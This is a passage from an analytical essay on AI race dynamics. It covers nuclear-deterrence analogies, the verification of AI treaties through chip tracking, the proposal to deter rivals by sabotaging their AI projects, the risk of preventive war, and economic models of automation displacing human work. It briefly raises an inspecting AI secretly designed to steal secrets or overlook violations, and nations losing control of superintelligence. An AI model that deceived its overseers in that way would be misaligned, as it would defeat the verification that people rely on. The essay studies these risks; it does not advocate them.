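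A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate. Jervis explains that it eases the security dilemma because both sides can have it at once, and either can protect it for much less than the other would have to spend to overcome it. He estimated in 1978 that the United States spent less than 1 percent of its national income on deterring a direct attack. Missile defences can upset the balance, since a country that could shoot down the few missiles that survived its first strike might risk attacking. For this reason the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their defences as well as their weapons.

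An AI equivalent would have to let a country that had fallen behind, or lost its data centres, still do unacceptable harm to the leader. Hidden backup models and chips would help the country recover from an attack, but a leader with far better AI might never need to attack. Hatz describes a proposal by Seth Baum and colleagues that countries threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure. This could protect data centres, but it would not stop a rival from pulling ahead peacefully. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal for deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction, relies on sabotaging a project before it succeeds, so it does not need anything to survive afterwards.

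If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect their owners from a country with AGI, the existing nuclear balance limits what the winner of an AI race could do.

The most serious weakness in the nuclear comparison is that there is no known level of AI that would be enough for a country's security. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can reliably retaliate. A country certain it could destroy 50 enemy cities gains little from being able to destroy 500. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which AI would stop adding to a country's power, so a government that is satisfied today may feel threatened after its rival's next advance.

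An article from the Lowy Institute goes further, arguing that deterrence fails completely with AGI because the first country to have it would gain an almost unlimited monopoly. But the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and could not dictate terms to Stalin. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Secretary of State James Byrnes took a more cooperative approach in late 1945 after realising that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations. An AI monopoly could be more powerful, since the AI might help its owner widen the lead. The Lowy argument therefore depends on AGI giving its owner a decisive strategic advantage, which remains doubtful against a nuclear-armed rival.

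### "Better dead than Red"

Some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red", meaning that they would rather risk nuclear war than lose to communism. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials will reason the same way about AI and accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control rather than fall behind. This attitude corresponds to full enmity in the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. If two countries each ran an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 19 percent, and with three countries it would be 27 percent.

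Hendrycks and colleagues offer the physicist Arthur Compton as a better example. Some Manhattan Project scientists had worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton set the highest acceptable risk of this at three in a million, more than 30,000 times lower than 10 percent.

In his memoirs, Compton dated this exchange with Oppenheimer about the danger to the summer of 1942, when both men feared a German bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues place it after Germany's defeat, which would suggest that the scientists were cautious because their race was over. Compton wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. So even people who believe they are racing against a monstrous enemy can refuse some risks. It probably helped that calculations soon showed the danger to be negligible, so Compton never had to choose. Nobody can yet do the equivalent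 calculation for superintelligence.

Politicians have accepted much larger risks. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. But Kennedy was bargaining, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could remove the danger by withdrawing his missiles, as he did. A country that trains an AI it may not be able to control takes the risk even if its rival gives way at once. The rival's retreat helps only if the country uses the extra time to make its own system safer. So whatever the slogan's merits in a nuclear crisis, it gives less support to gambling on AI.

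### What inspectors could check

The best argument that an AI agreement could be verified is that training the most capable models takes very large numbers of advanced chips, and a few companies make nearly all of them. Hatz describes work by Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear inspections and concluded that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than what inspectors have already done. His conclusion depends on focusing on things like chips and developing the methods and institutions in advance.

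Hendrycks and colleagues describe several tools for tracking AI chips. Governments could license each sale and keep a register of where the chips go. A chip can time signals from known points to estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is accurate enough to show which country it is in. Tamper-evident cameras could confirm that registered chips stay in their data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium on AI, partly because nobody could verify it, but these tools would help to verify one.

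The largest sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a data centre with 100,000 chips needs about 140 megawatts. It needs substations and gives off a lot of heat, and satellites can detect both. A government could build underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this takes three to five times as long.

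Chips are also easier for inspectors to police than nuclear materials in one respect. A hidden stock of plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years, while chips wear out or become outdated within several years, so a country that wanted to cheat for long would need a secret supply of new ones.

It is much harder to tell what a data centre is doing than what uranium is for. Inspectors can distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is, usually about 5 percent for fuel and 90 percent for a bomb. A data centre's chips, however, can answer customers' questions and train a more dangerous model on the same day. Inspectors could look at the code, but then they might learn a company's secrets, which is the problem the superpowers faced in 1946.

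Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI system examine the code on site and report only whether the project complies, though they call the idea speculative. This would improve on the human inspections proposed in 1946, because a human inspector can't forget what he has seen. But both countries would first have to trust the inspecting AI. If one of them built it, the other would suspect that it was secretly designed to steal secrets or overlook violations.

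Better algorithms gradually weaken any limit based on hardware. If the computing power needed to train a model halves every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,600 of the same chips in four years and about 24 in eight. The electrical power required would fall from 140 megawatts to about 2, and then to 34 kilowatts, which an office building could supply. Rendall and colleagues also expect that people could eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

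An agreement could slow this erosion by limiting chips, since researchers often need large experiments to find better algorithms. It could also lower the limit each year, but lower limits would soon affect universities and ordinary businesses, and inspectors would have far more sites to watch. A chip register also could not undo a leak. Hatz notes that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. Unlike a thief who steals a single bomb, somebody who copies a model can run it on any suitable chips.

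Verification through hardware could therefore work for several years but probably not for several decades. That may be long enough if the agreement is meant to give researchers time to make AI safe. An agreement meant to prevent superintelligence permanently would need some other way to detect cheating.

### Whether nuclear peace was luck

All these lessons assume that the Cold War ended without a nuclear war partly because people did something right, but it may have been luck. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. Kristensen and Norris estimated that even in 2013, the United States and Russia could together launch about 1,800 warheads within 5 to 15 minutes of an order, which left little time to discover a mistake.

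The absence of a nuclear war so far shows only that the risk has not been extremely high. If the chance of one had been 1 percent every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the world would still have had a 46 percent chance of avoiding it until now. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance would have been 93 percent. The difference matters over longer periods, because a 1 percent annual risk leaves only a 5 percent chance of going 300 years without a nuclear war.

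Rendall and colleagues consider it a statistical near-certainty that deterrence will eventually fail, and they worry that early success in aligning AI could make governments similarly complacent. Their conclusion about deterrence holds if the yearly risk never falls towards zero. Defenders of deterrence can answer that governments have learned from their crises, as when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. Fear of destruction also gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to look for a way out, so deterrence may have worked then even if they also needed luck.

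If luck played a large part in avoiding nuclear war, a lasting balance of terror is a poor model for AI, even if one can be designed. It would add another yearly risk of catastrophe to the nuclear one, which still exists. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this, since they do not intend their proposed standoff to last for decades.

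## Deterrence by sabotage and the danger of preventive war

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a standoff over AI because they expect governments to attack one another's AI projects anyway and would prefer those attacks to follow known rules. They base this argument on the reasoning behind preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later.

### Why a state might strike first

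War harms both sides, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer. James Fearon argued in his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" that states sometimes fight anyway, partly because of the commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to respect its rival's interests, but nothing will force it to keep that promise later.

Suppose states A and B share something worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and the war does 100 in damage to each. Each can expect 400 from fighting (half of 1,000, minus 100), so both do better with an even split, which gives them 500 each. But suppose B will be unbeatable from next year. B could then take everything, so the most A can count on from peace is this year's 100. A does better by fighting now, even if B sincerely means to keep sharing. A would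 do better by giving in only if the war did it more than 400 in damage, which a nuclear war could easily do.

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that major wars usually begin when a strong state fears a steep decline. One of his main cases is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried that Russia would soon be too strong to beat. They had years to watch Russia grow, but an intelligence explosion might give a government only months.

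Besides domination, a government might fear another country losing control of a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this would endanger that country's allies as well as its enemies. They also worry that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models.

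The danger of war might not end when a state wins the race, because the winner might attack too. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, presents a framework of the conditions that push states towards preventive war. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is plausible, because a state with a monopoly would probably have stronger forces and less to fear from fighting.

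### What the sabotage proposal involves

Hendrycks and Khoja compare mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole dominance, to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down.

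Rivals would need to monitor one another's chips, data centres and use of computing power, and know roughly what the leading scientists were working on. They would also have to distinguish a data centre used in a bid for dominance from one that only runs chatbots. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want governments to discuss which projects would provoke sabotage, to allow inspections, and to build data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people.

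They also want governments to avoid hardening their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a threat. This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down American laboratories, because it is hard to keep out thieves without also keeping out saboteurs. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* accepts that people who favour MAIM shouldn't want AI companies to reach the highest level of security.

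Hendrycks and Khoja believe much of this situation already exists. As part of their ordinary work, intelligence agencies spy on foreign AI projects and military cyber units prepare attacks on them. Security at most AI companies is lax, large data centres are hard to bury, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

All this shows that states could do a lot of damage, but not that they are willing to. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis asks why we don't already see threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. Sabotage might be happening in secret, but a threat deters only if the other side knows about it. In public, Washington and Beijing have mostly relied on export controls and talks.

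### Seeing a breakthrough in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) describes two mistakes that a state relying on sabotage can make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and fail to act in time. Chips and buildings are the easiest to watch, but better algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model built far more cheaply than those of its American competitors.

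Even good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance each year of making a real bid for dominance. Suppose also that a state's analysts notice 90 percent of real bids, but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. About two thirds of their alarms will be false. If they demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, they will miss more real bids.

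Arnold adds that each side may feel pressure to attack first because it expects the other to. He also thinks China can spy on American companies more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, although Chinese developers reveal a good deal by publishing their models. Spying to check a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these problems come with any race to superintelligence, and that inspections and agreed warnings would reduce them. They add that, on most projections, fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. The first reply is only partly convincing, because although governments would misread one another anyway, a government with sabotage plans ready can act on a mistake sooner. Inspections would help more than anything else in the proposal, but they require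 cooperation that rivals in a race may refuse.

### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this leaves almost no margin for error if progress from that point is fast. Developers also approach the line gradually, as AI takes over more of their research, and it is hard to say what percentage of the research must be automated before a foreign government should resort to sabotage.

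Moving the line back to earlier capabilities doesn't fully solve this. A model that is better at programming in general is usually better at AI research too, so a ban on dangerous research skills would also cover ordinary products. Abecassis also finds the reasoning circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

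Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. In a similar example from Delaney, Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft, but it is still more cautious than it would be if NATO countries never shot any down.

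Both examples concern hostile acts that bring the attacker little ordinary benefit. An AI company has strong commercial reasons to keep moving towards the line, and may not see itself as a threat to anyone. Vague threats would probably deter a secret military project better than they would slow a whole industry.

Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see a violation more easily, but everyone would have to delay some of the benefits of AI. This would turn MAIM into a way to enforce a halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly wrote in 2023 that countries in an agreement to stop frontier development should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

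### Whether sabotage would stop anyone

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that an attacker could be confident of success, because a country could rebuild a ruined data centre, move its training elsewhere or spread the work over many sites. Abecassis notes that developers who discover tampering can go back to an earlier saved version of the model. In the AI war games he has seen, sabotage slowed both countries but never stopped either. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached.

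A moderate chance of failure won't deter a government that expects success to bring world domination. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 and its project costs 5. It will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage is more than 95 percent likely to succeed. Now suppose that going ahead also carries a 10 percent chance of a war that the government counts as a loss of 500. It will then hold back if it thinks sabotage is more than 45 percent likely to succeed. Most of the deterrence in this example comes from the risk of war, which MAIM is supposed to reduce.

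Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). A government loses its project whether it obeys the threat and halts or ignores the threat and is attacked, so it may as well continue and risk the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. A country that expects attacks has to spend money and effort on protection, which slows it down. Rivals can push developers towards safer methods by saving their worst threats for the riskiest ones, such as fully automated research. And a country that presses on through repeated warnings reveals its intentions. These are good arguments for a more modest proposal, which is to slow the race rather than secure a stable balance. Once AI had sped up a leader's research, losing even a few months could set it back a long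 way, and its rivals could use that time to catch up or negotiate.

### Attacking a nuclear power's data centres

A country threatened with sabotage can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than a nuclear war. The United States could also promise massive retaliation in advance and harden its data centres, a strategy that Wildeford and Delaney call risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

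Attacks on data centres became less theoretical in March 2026, when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, neither of which has nuclear weapons. In August, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). Yam News, a Taiwanese site, reported that he wants the US government to rehearse how and when it might stop China from getting AGI first, and that the options he discussed include strikes on data centres. Stokes acknowledged that such strikes could lead to full-scale war. He also doesn't think that the first country with AGI would automatically dominate the world, so the government would be preparing to risk war over an advantage that might not be decisive.

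Within ten days of the report's publication, Hu Xijin, the former editor of China's state-run *Global Times*, responded that Beijing should treat such an attack as a declaration of war. He wanted China to hit back at American bases and data centres in the region and at targets in the United States itself, and he discussed the need for more nuclear weapons. Hu is a prominent commentator but doesn't speak for the government, and he said he was trying to deter a war.

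Delaney estimates the odds that MAIM would work. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect the United States to disempower it if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working roughly as its proponents predict. They also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That need not mean nuclear war, since the attacks might be purely digital. All the numbers are one researcher's guesses, but if they are reasonable, the 17 percent risk deserves as much weight as the 25 percent chance of success.

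RAND researchers have proposed ways to avoid relying on such threats. Mazarr suggests mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry and the systems around it harder to disrupt, much as the superpowers made their nuclear forces harder to destroy. Resilience makes an attack less worthwhile without requiring anyone to identify a breakthrough. But it doesn't address a rival's fear of domination, and could increase that fear, because a country with well-protected AI is harder to stop.

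Assurances would address that fear if rivals believed them. Delaney considers whether the United States could build AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block attempts to make systems without that restriction. He doubts that it would limit itself so strictly. China would also need a way to verify the restriction.

### How AI could unsettle nuclear forces

Advances in AI could make nuclear war more likely even if nobody attacks a data centre. A country that can track enemy submarines and mobile launchers may be able to destroy them before they fire. Such tracking has to be very good before it matters. Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea and its enemy has an independent 20 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all four is then less than 0.2 percent. If the chance of finding each one rises to 80 percent, the chance of finding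 all four is 41 percent. Fearon thinks countermeasures could keep enough weapons hidden. But Rendall and colleagues worry that a frightened government would meanwhile take steps such as preparing to launch at the first warning.

Some governments might hand the launch decision to a machine. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, designed to allow retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Several nuclear powers have promised that people will stay in control. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep that promise, because a weaker state that is falling behind has the most to gain from retaliation that nobody can prevent.

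Keeping a person in charge may not be enough. In a crisis, leaders would have minutes to judge a large amount of information sorted by AI, and an enemy could have manipulated the AI. Stanislav Petrov distrusted his warning system in 1983, but an officer might find it harder to overrule a system that was usually right and gave persuasive explanations. Rendall and colleagues also cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that an AI that assumed perfectly rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that the human officials avoided.

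Hidden cyberattacks add another danger. A country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already disabled some of its weapons. It would overestimate its strength and demand too much, and the enemy, knowing about the disabled weapons, would refuse to yield. The enemy couldn't easily correct the mistake, since revealing the attack would let the victim repair the damage.

AI could also make nuclear war less likely. It might help leaders recognise false alarms, help inspectors monitor treaties or make nuclear weapons easier to protect. Rendall and colleagues mention that it might even let states make binding commitments, which would remove the cause of war in Fearon's example. Nobody knows whether the good effects will outweigh the bad. A race probably makes the balance worse, because militaries in a hurry will install systems before understanding how those systems fail.

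### Taiwan and the supply of chips

A large share of the world's most advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. The race would give China a new reason to act, because a blockade could slow American AI without an attack on American soil.

A blockade of Taiwan would currently also cut off chips that Chinese companies use. China would have less to lose once its own chipmakers could replace them, so American export controls may gradually weaken one of the restraints on Beijing by encouraging self-sufficiency. Delaney notes that attacks on American data centres would seem less extreme if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. War over Taiwan may therefore be a more realistic danger than a surprise strike on a laboratory.

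### Why governments might not fight over AI

Governments may not believe in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect many officials to dismiss it as science fiction, and Delaney thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to it. But disbelief is a fragile protection against war, because if officials change their minds only once a rival's AI is visibly improving itself, they will have to decide about war in a hurry, with few agreements in place.

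Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over missiles that its aircraft had photographed in Cuba, but photographs of a data centre would prove much less.

A lagging state could also steal the leader's model, which would take far fewer resources than war. One commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay in defence of MAIM counts theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. Poor security may therefore help keep the peace between the great powers, although it also makes dangerous models available to more people. But theft won't reassure a state that lacks the chips to run the stolen model.

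### Whether racing makes war likelier

Some danger of war would remain without a race. A country whose AI improved much faster than everyone else's would present its rivals with the commitment problem even if it had never tried to beat them. A treaty to halt AI would also carry some risk of war if its members enforced it with airstrikes.

One argument for racing is that it keeps the peace, because two countries that both race may stay close in capability, and near equals have less reason to fear sudden domination. This works while AI advances slowly. Once AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months can become a large gap in capability, and a close race gives each side little time to find out what the other has.

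A government that announces it is racing for dominance also encourages its rivals to plan for the worst, and the secrecy of a race makes them less likely to believe later reassurances. On balance, war seems more likely in a race than if AI made the same progress more slowly and openly, though Burdette and Demelash are probably right that it is still unlikely. The most dangerous period would be when AI takes over AI research, so slowing that period down and letting rivals watch would probably do more to prevent a war than threatening to bomb data centres.

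## How competition could make human work unnecessary

People could lose their economic importance in peacetime, through ordinary business decisions that each make sense. The argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do a task more cheaply than a person.
2. Firms that use it undercut firms that don't, which must adopt it or shrink.
3. Money that used to go to wages goes to whoever owns the AI and the computers it runs on.
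4. As this happens to one task after another, the economy stops depending on human work.

The competitors here are mostly the firms that use AI, such as banks and hauliers, rather than the few that build it. But the two contests are connected. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AI developers are racing largely for the chance to replace workers, which could earn them a significant part of the world's $100 trillion yearly output. If they continue, he expects AI itself to be the "inevitable winner". Even a developer with no rivals would sell AI to competing firms, though probably at a higher price, so the race between developers mainly affects how soon and how cheaply AI can replace people.

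### Selection among firms

Suppose automated firms start with a tenth of a market, and the ratio of their sales to other firms' sales grows 10 percent a year. They reach half the market in about 23 years and nine tenths in about 46. If the ratio grows 30 percent a year, they reach half in a little over eight years.

Nobody has to choose this result. Human work would shrink to a small part of the market even if no firm that began with human staff ever replaced them. In practice, this would probably happen faster, because firms copy successful rivals.

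Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect the same pressure to reach management. If AI makes better and faster decisions about investment and suppliers, a company that insists on close human oversight will fall behind its competitors. They add that a firm can copy an AI system in moments, while a person takes years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for machines. Students may not train for a profession they expect AI to take over, which would leave firms with fewer skilled people to hire and more reason to automate.

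The calculation assumes a steady advantage. That advantage could shrink if customers prefer firms with human staff, and a law that bound every firm in the market could remove it.

Firms have a reason of their own to limit automation, since workers are also customers, but *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) finds in a model that even firms that foresee the lost sales will automate too much. Suppose an industry has five firms, a worker costs 100, and the AI replacement costs 80. A dismissed worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the missing 70 on the industry's products. The firm saves 20 and the industry loses 35 in sales. Because the five firms share that loss equally, the firm that automates loses only 7 and comes out 13 ahead, while its rivals lose 28 between them.

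This is a prisoner's dilemma, and all the firms end up with lower profits. A monopolist would keep the worker, because it would bear the whole loss of 35. In this model, a universal basic income doesn't change the firm's decision, but a tax on each automated task does if it equals the loss of 28 that the firm causes its rivals.

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem persists when they relax this assumption. But owners can still spend the money saved on wages elsewhere or invest it in more data centres, which keeps it in the economy. The model is therefore better evidence that firms selling to workers could ruin one another than that the whole economy would shrink.

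### Comparative advantage and the price of computing

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at every task, its lead will be larger at some tasks than at others. If it is a thousand times as productive as a person at research and twice as productive at cooking, it makes sense to use scarce computers for research and let people cook.

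This gives people something to do, but it doesn't guarantee them a good wage. If $2 worth of computing and robot time can replace an hour of a cook's work, a restaurant that cares only about the food won't pay a cook more than $2 an hour.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what this means for a whole economy. He assumes that AI can do every kind of useful work given enough computing power, that computing power keeps growing without limit, and that markets are competitive, so workers and computers both earn what they add to output. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy, food and science are probably bottlenecks. His examples of supplementary work include hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics.

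Restrepo finds that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Comparative advantage does not reserve any of this work for people. Suppose every meal takes an hour of farming and an hour of cooking, and at first only people cook. Adding farm robots then produces no more meals, so somebody will put computers to work on cooking as well. After that, a human cook's work is worth only the computing power it saves.

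The same limit applies to supplementary work, because employers would automate it if wages exceeded the cost of the computing needed to do it. Wages stop rising with the economy but stay above zero, since computing power always has other valuable uses. The labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) falls towards zero. Labour gets at most 10 percent of income if computers supply 9 times as much work as people, measured by the computing power needed to replace the people, and at most 1 percent if they supply 99 times as much.

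Computers may be a long way from making human work unnecessary. Restrepo estimates the capacity of all today's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and that of a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18, which makes the world's computers equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. To match eight billion brains, even at the lower estimate, computing capacity would have to grow about 80,000-fold, or roughly 16 doublings. Better algorithms could shorten the wait if they do a person's work with less computing than a brain uses.

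Restrepo's title refers to how much the economy depends on human work, not to pay. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the economy he describes, he writes, "we would not be missed".

### What happens to wages on the way

Restrepo also concludes that total wages never fall below their level before AI. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive market, they must already earn at least the value of that output, because otherwise moving to the zone would increase total output.

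This assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and AI companies could outbid it for both. Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of such resources and that people would receive the income from them anyway, but the income from land would go to the people who own it.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise a more serious objection in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already live in a partly automated economy and could lose what they have gained from it.

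A model by Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, shows how large that loss could be. They rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over more complex ones as technology advances. The economy needs all the tasks, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for another. The table applies their equations to an economy with enough machines to do three times the work of its labour force. (It uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5.)

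| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 70% | 3.95 | 1.40 | 36% |
| 75% or more | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |

At first automation raises wages, because machines do part of the work and people are still scarce in the rest. Later, too many people crowd into the remaining tasks. Once machines can do more than 75 percent of tasks, some people have to compete with them for work, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine would earn. The final wage is no lower than the wage without automation, as Restrepo's result requires, but a worker who started when machines could do half the tasks has lost more than half their wage.

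Adding machines helps workers only if there are tasks that machines can't do. With ten times as many machines, the wage rises from 1 to about 9.5 if a quarter of tasks still require people, and labour gets 77 percent of income. If machines can do everything, the wage stays at 1 and labour gets 3 percent. Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever if enough human tasks are too complex to automate at any given time, but that they collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of human tasks and machines reach it. In their simulations of full automation within five or 20 years, wages collapse while the economy grows about ten times as fast as it otherwise would.

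Other models also give more consistent results for the labour share than for wages. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that full automation of production would lower the labour share, but that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how much natural resources matter. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would currently raise average wages and lower the labour share, though wages in some sectors could fall. That would put today's economy before the peak in the table.

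Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could greatly benefit workers but would sacrifice a growing share of output. Competition makes that choice harder, because a firm or country that slowed down alone would fall behind. In Restrepo's model, wages adjust smoothly if computing power is scarce, because firms can automate only as fast as they get more of it. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for AI to learn new skills, they automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and some workers' pay drops suddenly. A race in which companies build data centres before they have the AI they hope to run there makes these sudden drops more likely.

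### Who would own the economy

A falling labour share would matter less if everyone owned a similar share of the machines. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, explains why ownership would probably become more unequal. In the past, capital accumulation limited itself because tools needed people to use them. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich bought more hammers, each hammer earned less and each pair of hands earned more. Robots that can work without people would remove that limit.

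Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Many others own little besides a house, which can't help to make chips or robots. Trammell suggests that after full automation the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved and invested alike. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

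But the rich tend to save more than other people and can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors. The arithmetic of the automated firms then applies to personal wealth too. If a group owns a tenth of all wealth, and its wealth grows 10 percent a year relative to the rest, it owns half after 23 years. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import equipment for underused workers to operate.

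Trammell's conclusions depend on capital replacing labour completely and on governments redistributing little. He assumes full automation and makes no claim about when it will arrive.

Kulveit and colleagues describe *relative* economic disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable or even get richer, through investments or public payments, but their share of the economy shrinks. Consumers now account for about 70 percent of spending in the United States, so firms mostly make what people want. If AI systems came to direct most spending, the economy might grow quickly while serving purposes that have little to do with people.

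In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI companies could bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities, even if their wages stay the same. Restrepo's zone without AI would fail in this situation.

The relative kind follows fairly directly from the models of full automation. For the absolute kind to occur, AI would also have to make natural resources scarcer faster than it found substitutes for them, and the owners or governments who controlled the new wealth would have to let people go without. Trammell notes that natural resources now receive only about 5 percent of world income and that this share shows little sign of rising.

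### Older accounts of the same pressure

The economist Robin Hanson described a version of this in the 1990s and later in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagined that engineers could scan human brains and run them as software. Because anyone could copy a willing worker, competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of running a copy, which is the same limit on pay as in Restrepo's model. Hanson expected ordinary people to live off their investments, and he was fairly optimistic about the lives of the copies.

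Nick Bostrom worried more about how competition would change minds. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he argued that humour, play, art and love may have survived because they once helped people reproduce or signal their qualities. In an economy of minds that can be edited and copied, those that gave these up to work harder might outnumber the rest. Competition could eventually favour efficient systems with no conscious experience. He thought only global coordination could reliably prevent this.

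Scott Alexander generalised the idea in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He argued that whenever competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value, those who sacrifice it tend to win, until everyone has given it up and nobody is better off. He thought the world isn't already much worse partly because employers and rulers have needed human beings, who have to eat, rest and be reasonably willing to cooperate. He feared that technology would remove that protection.

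These arguments describe tendencies but not how quickly they would take effect. They also treat competition as nearly unlimited, although laws, monopolies and habits restrain it in real economies. The later economic models specify more precisely the conditions under which people would lose out.

### Whether people would pay for people

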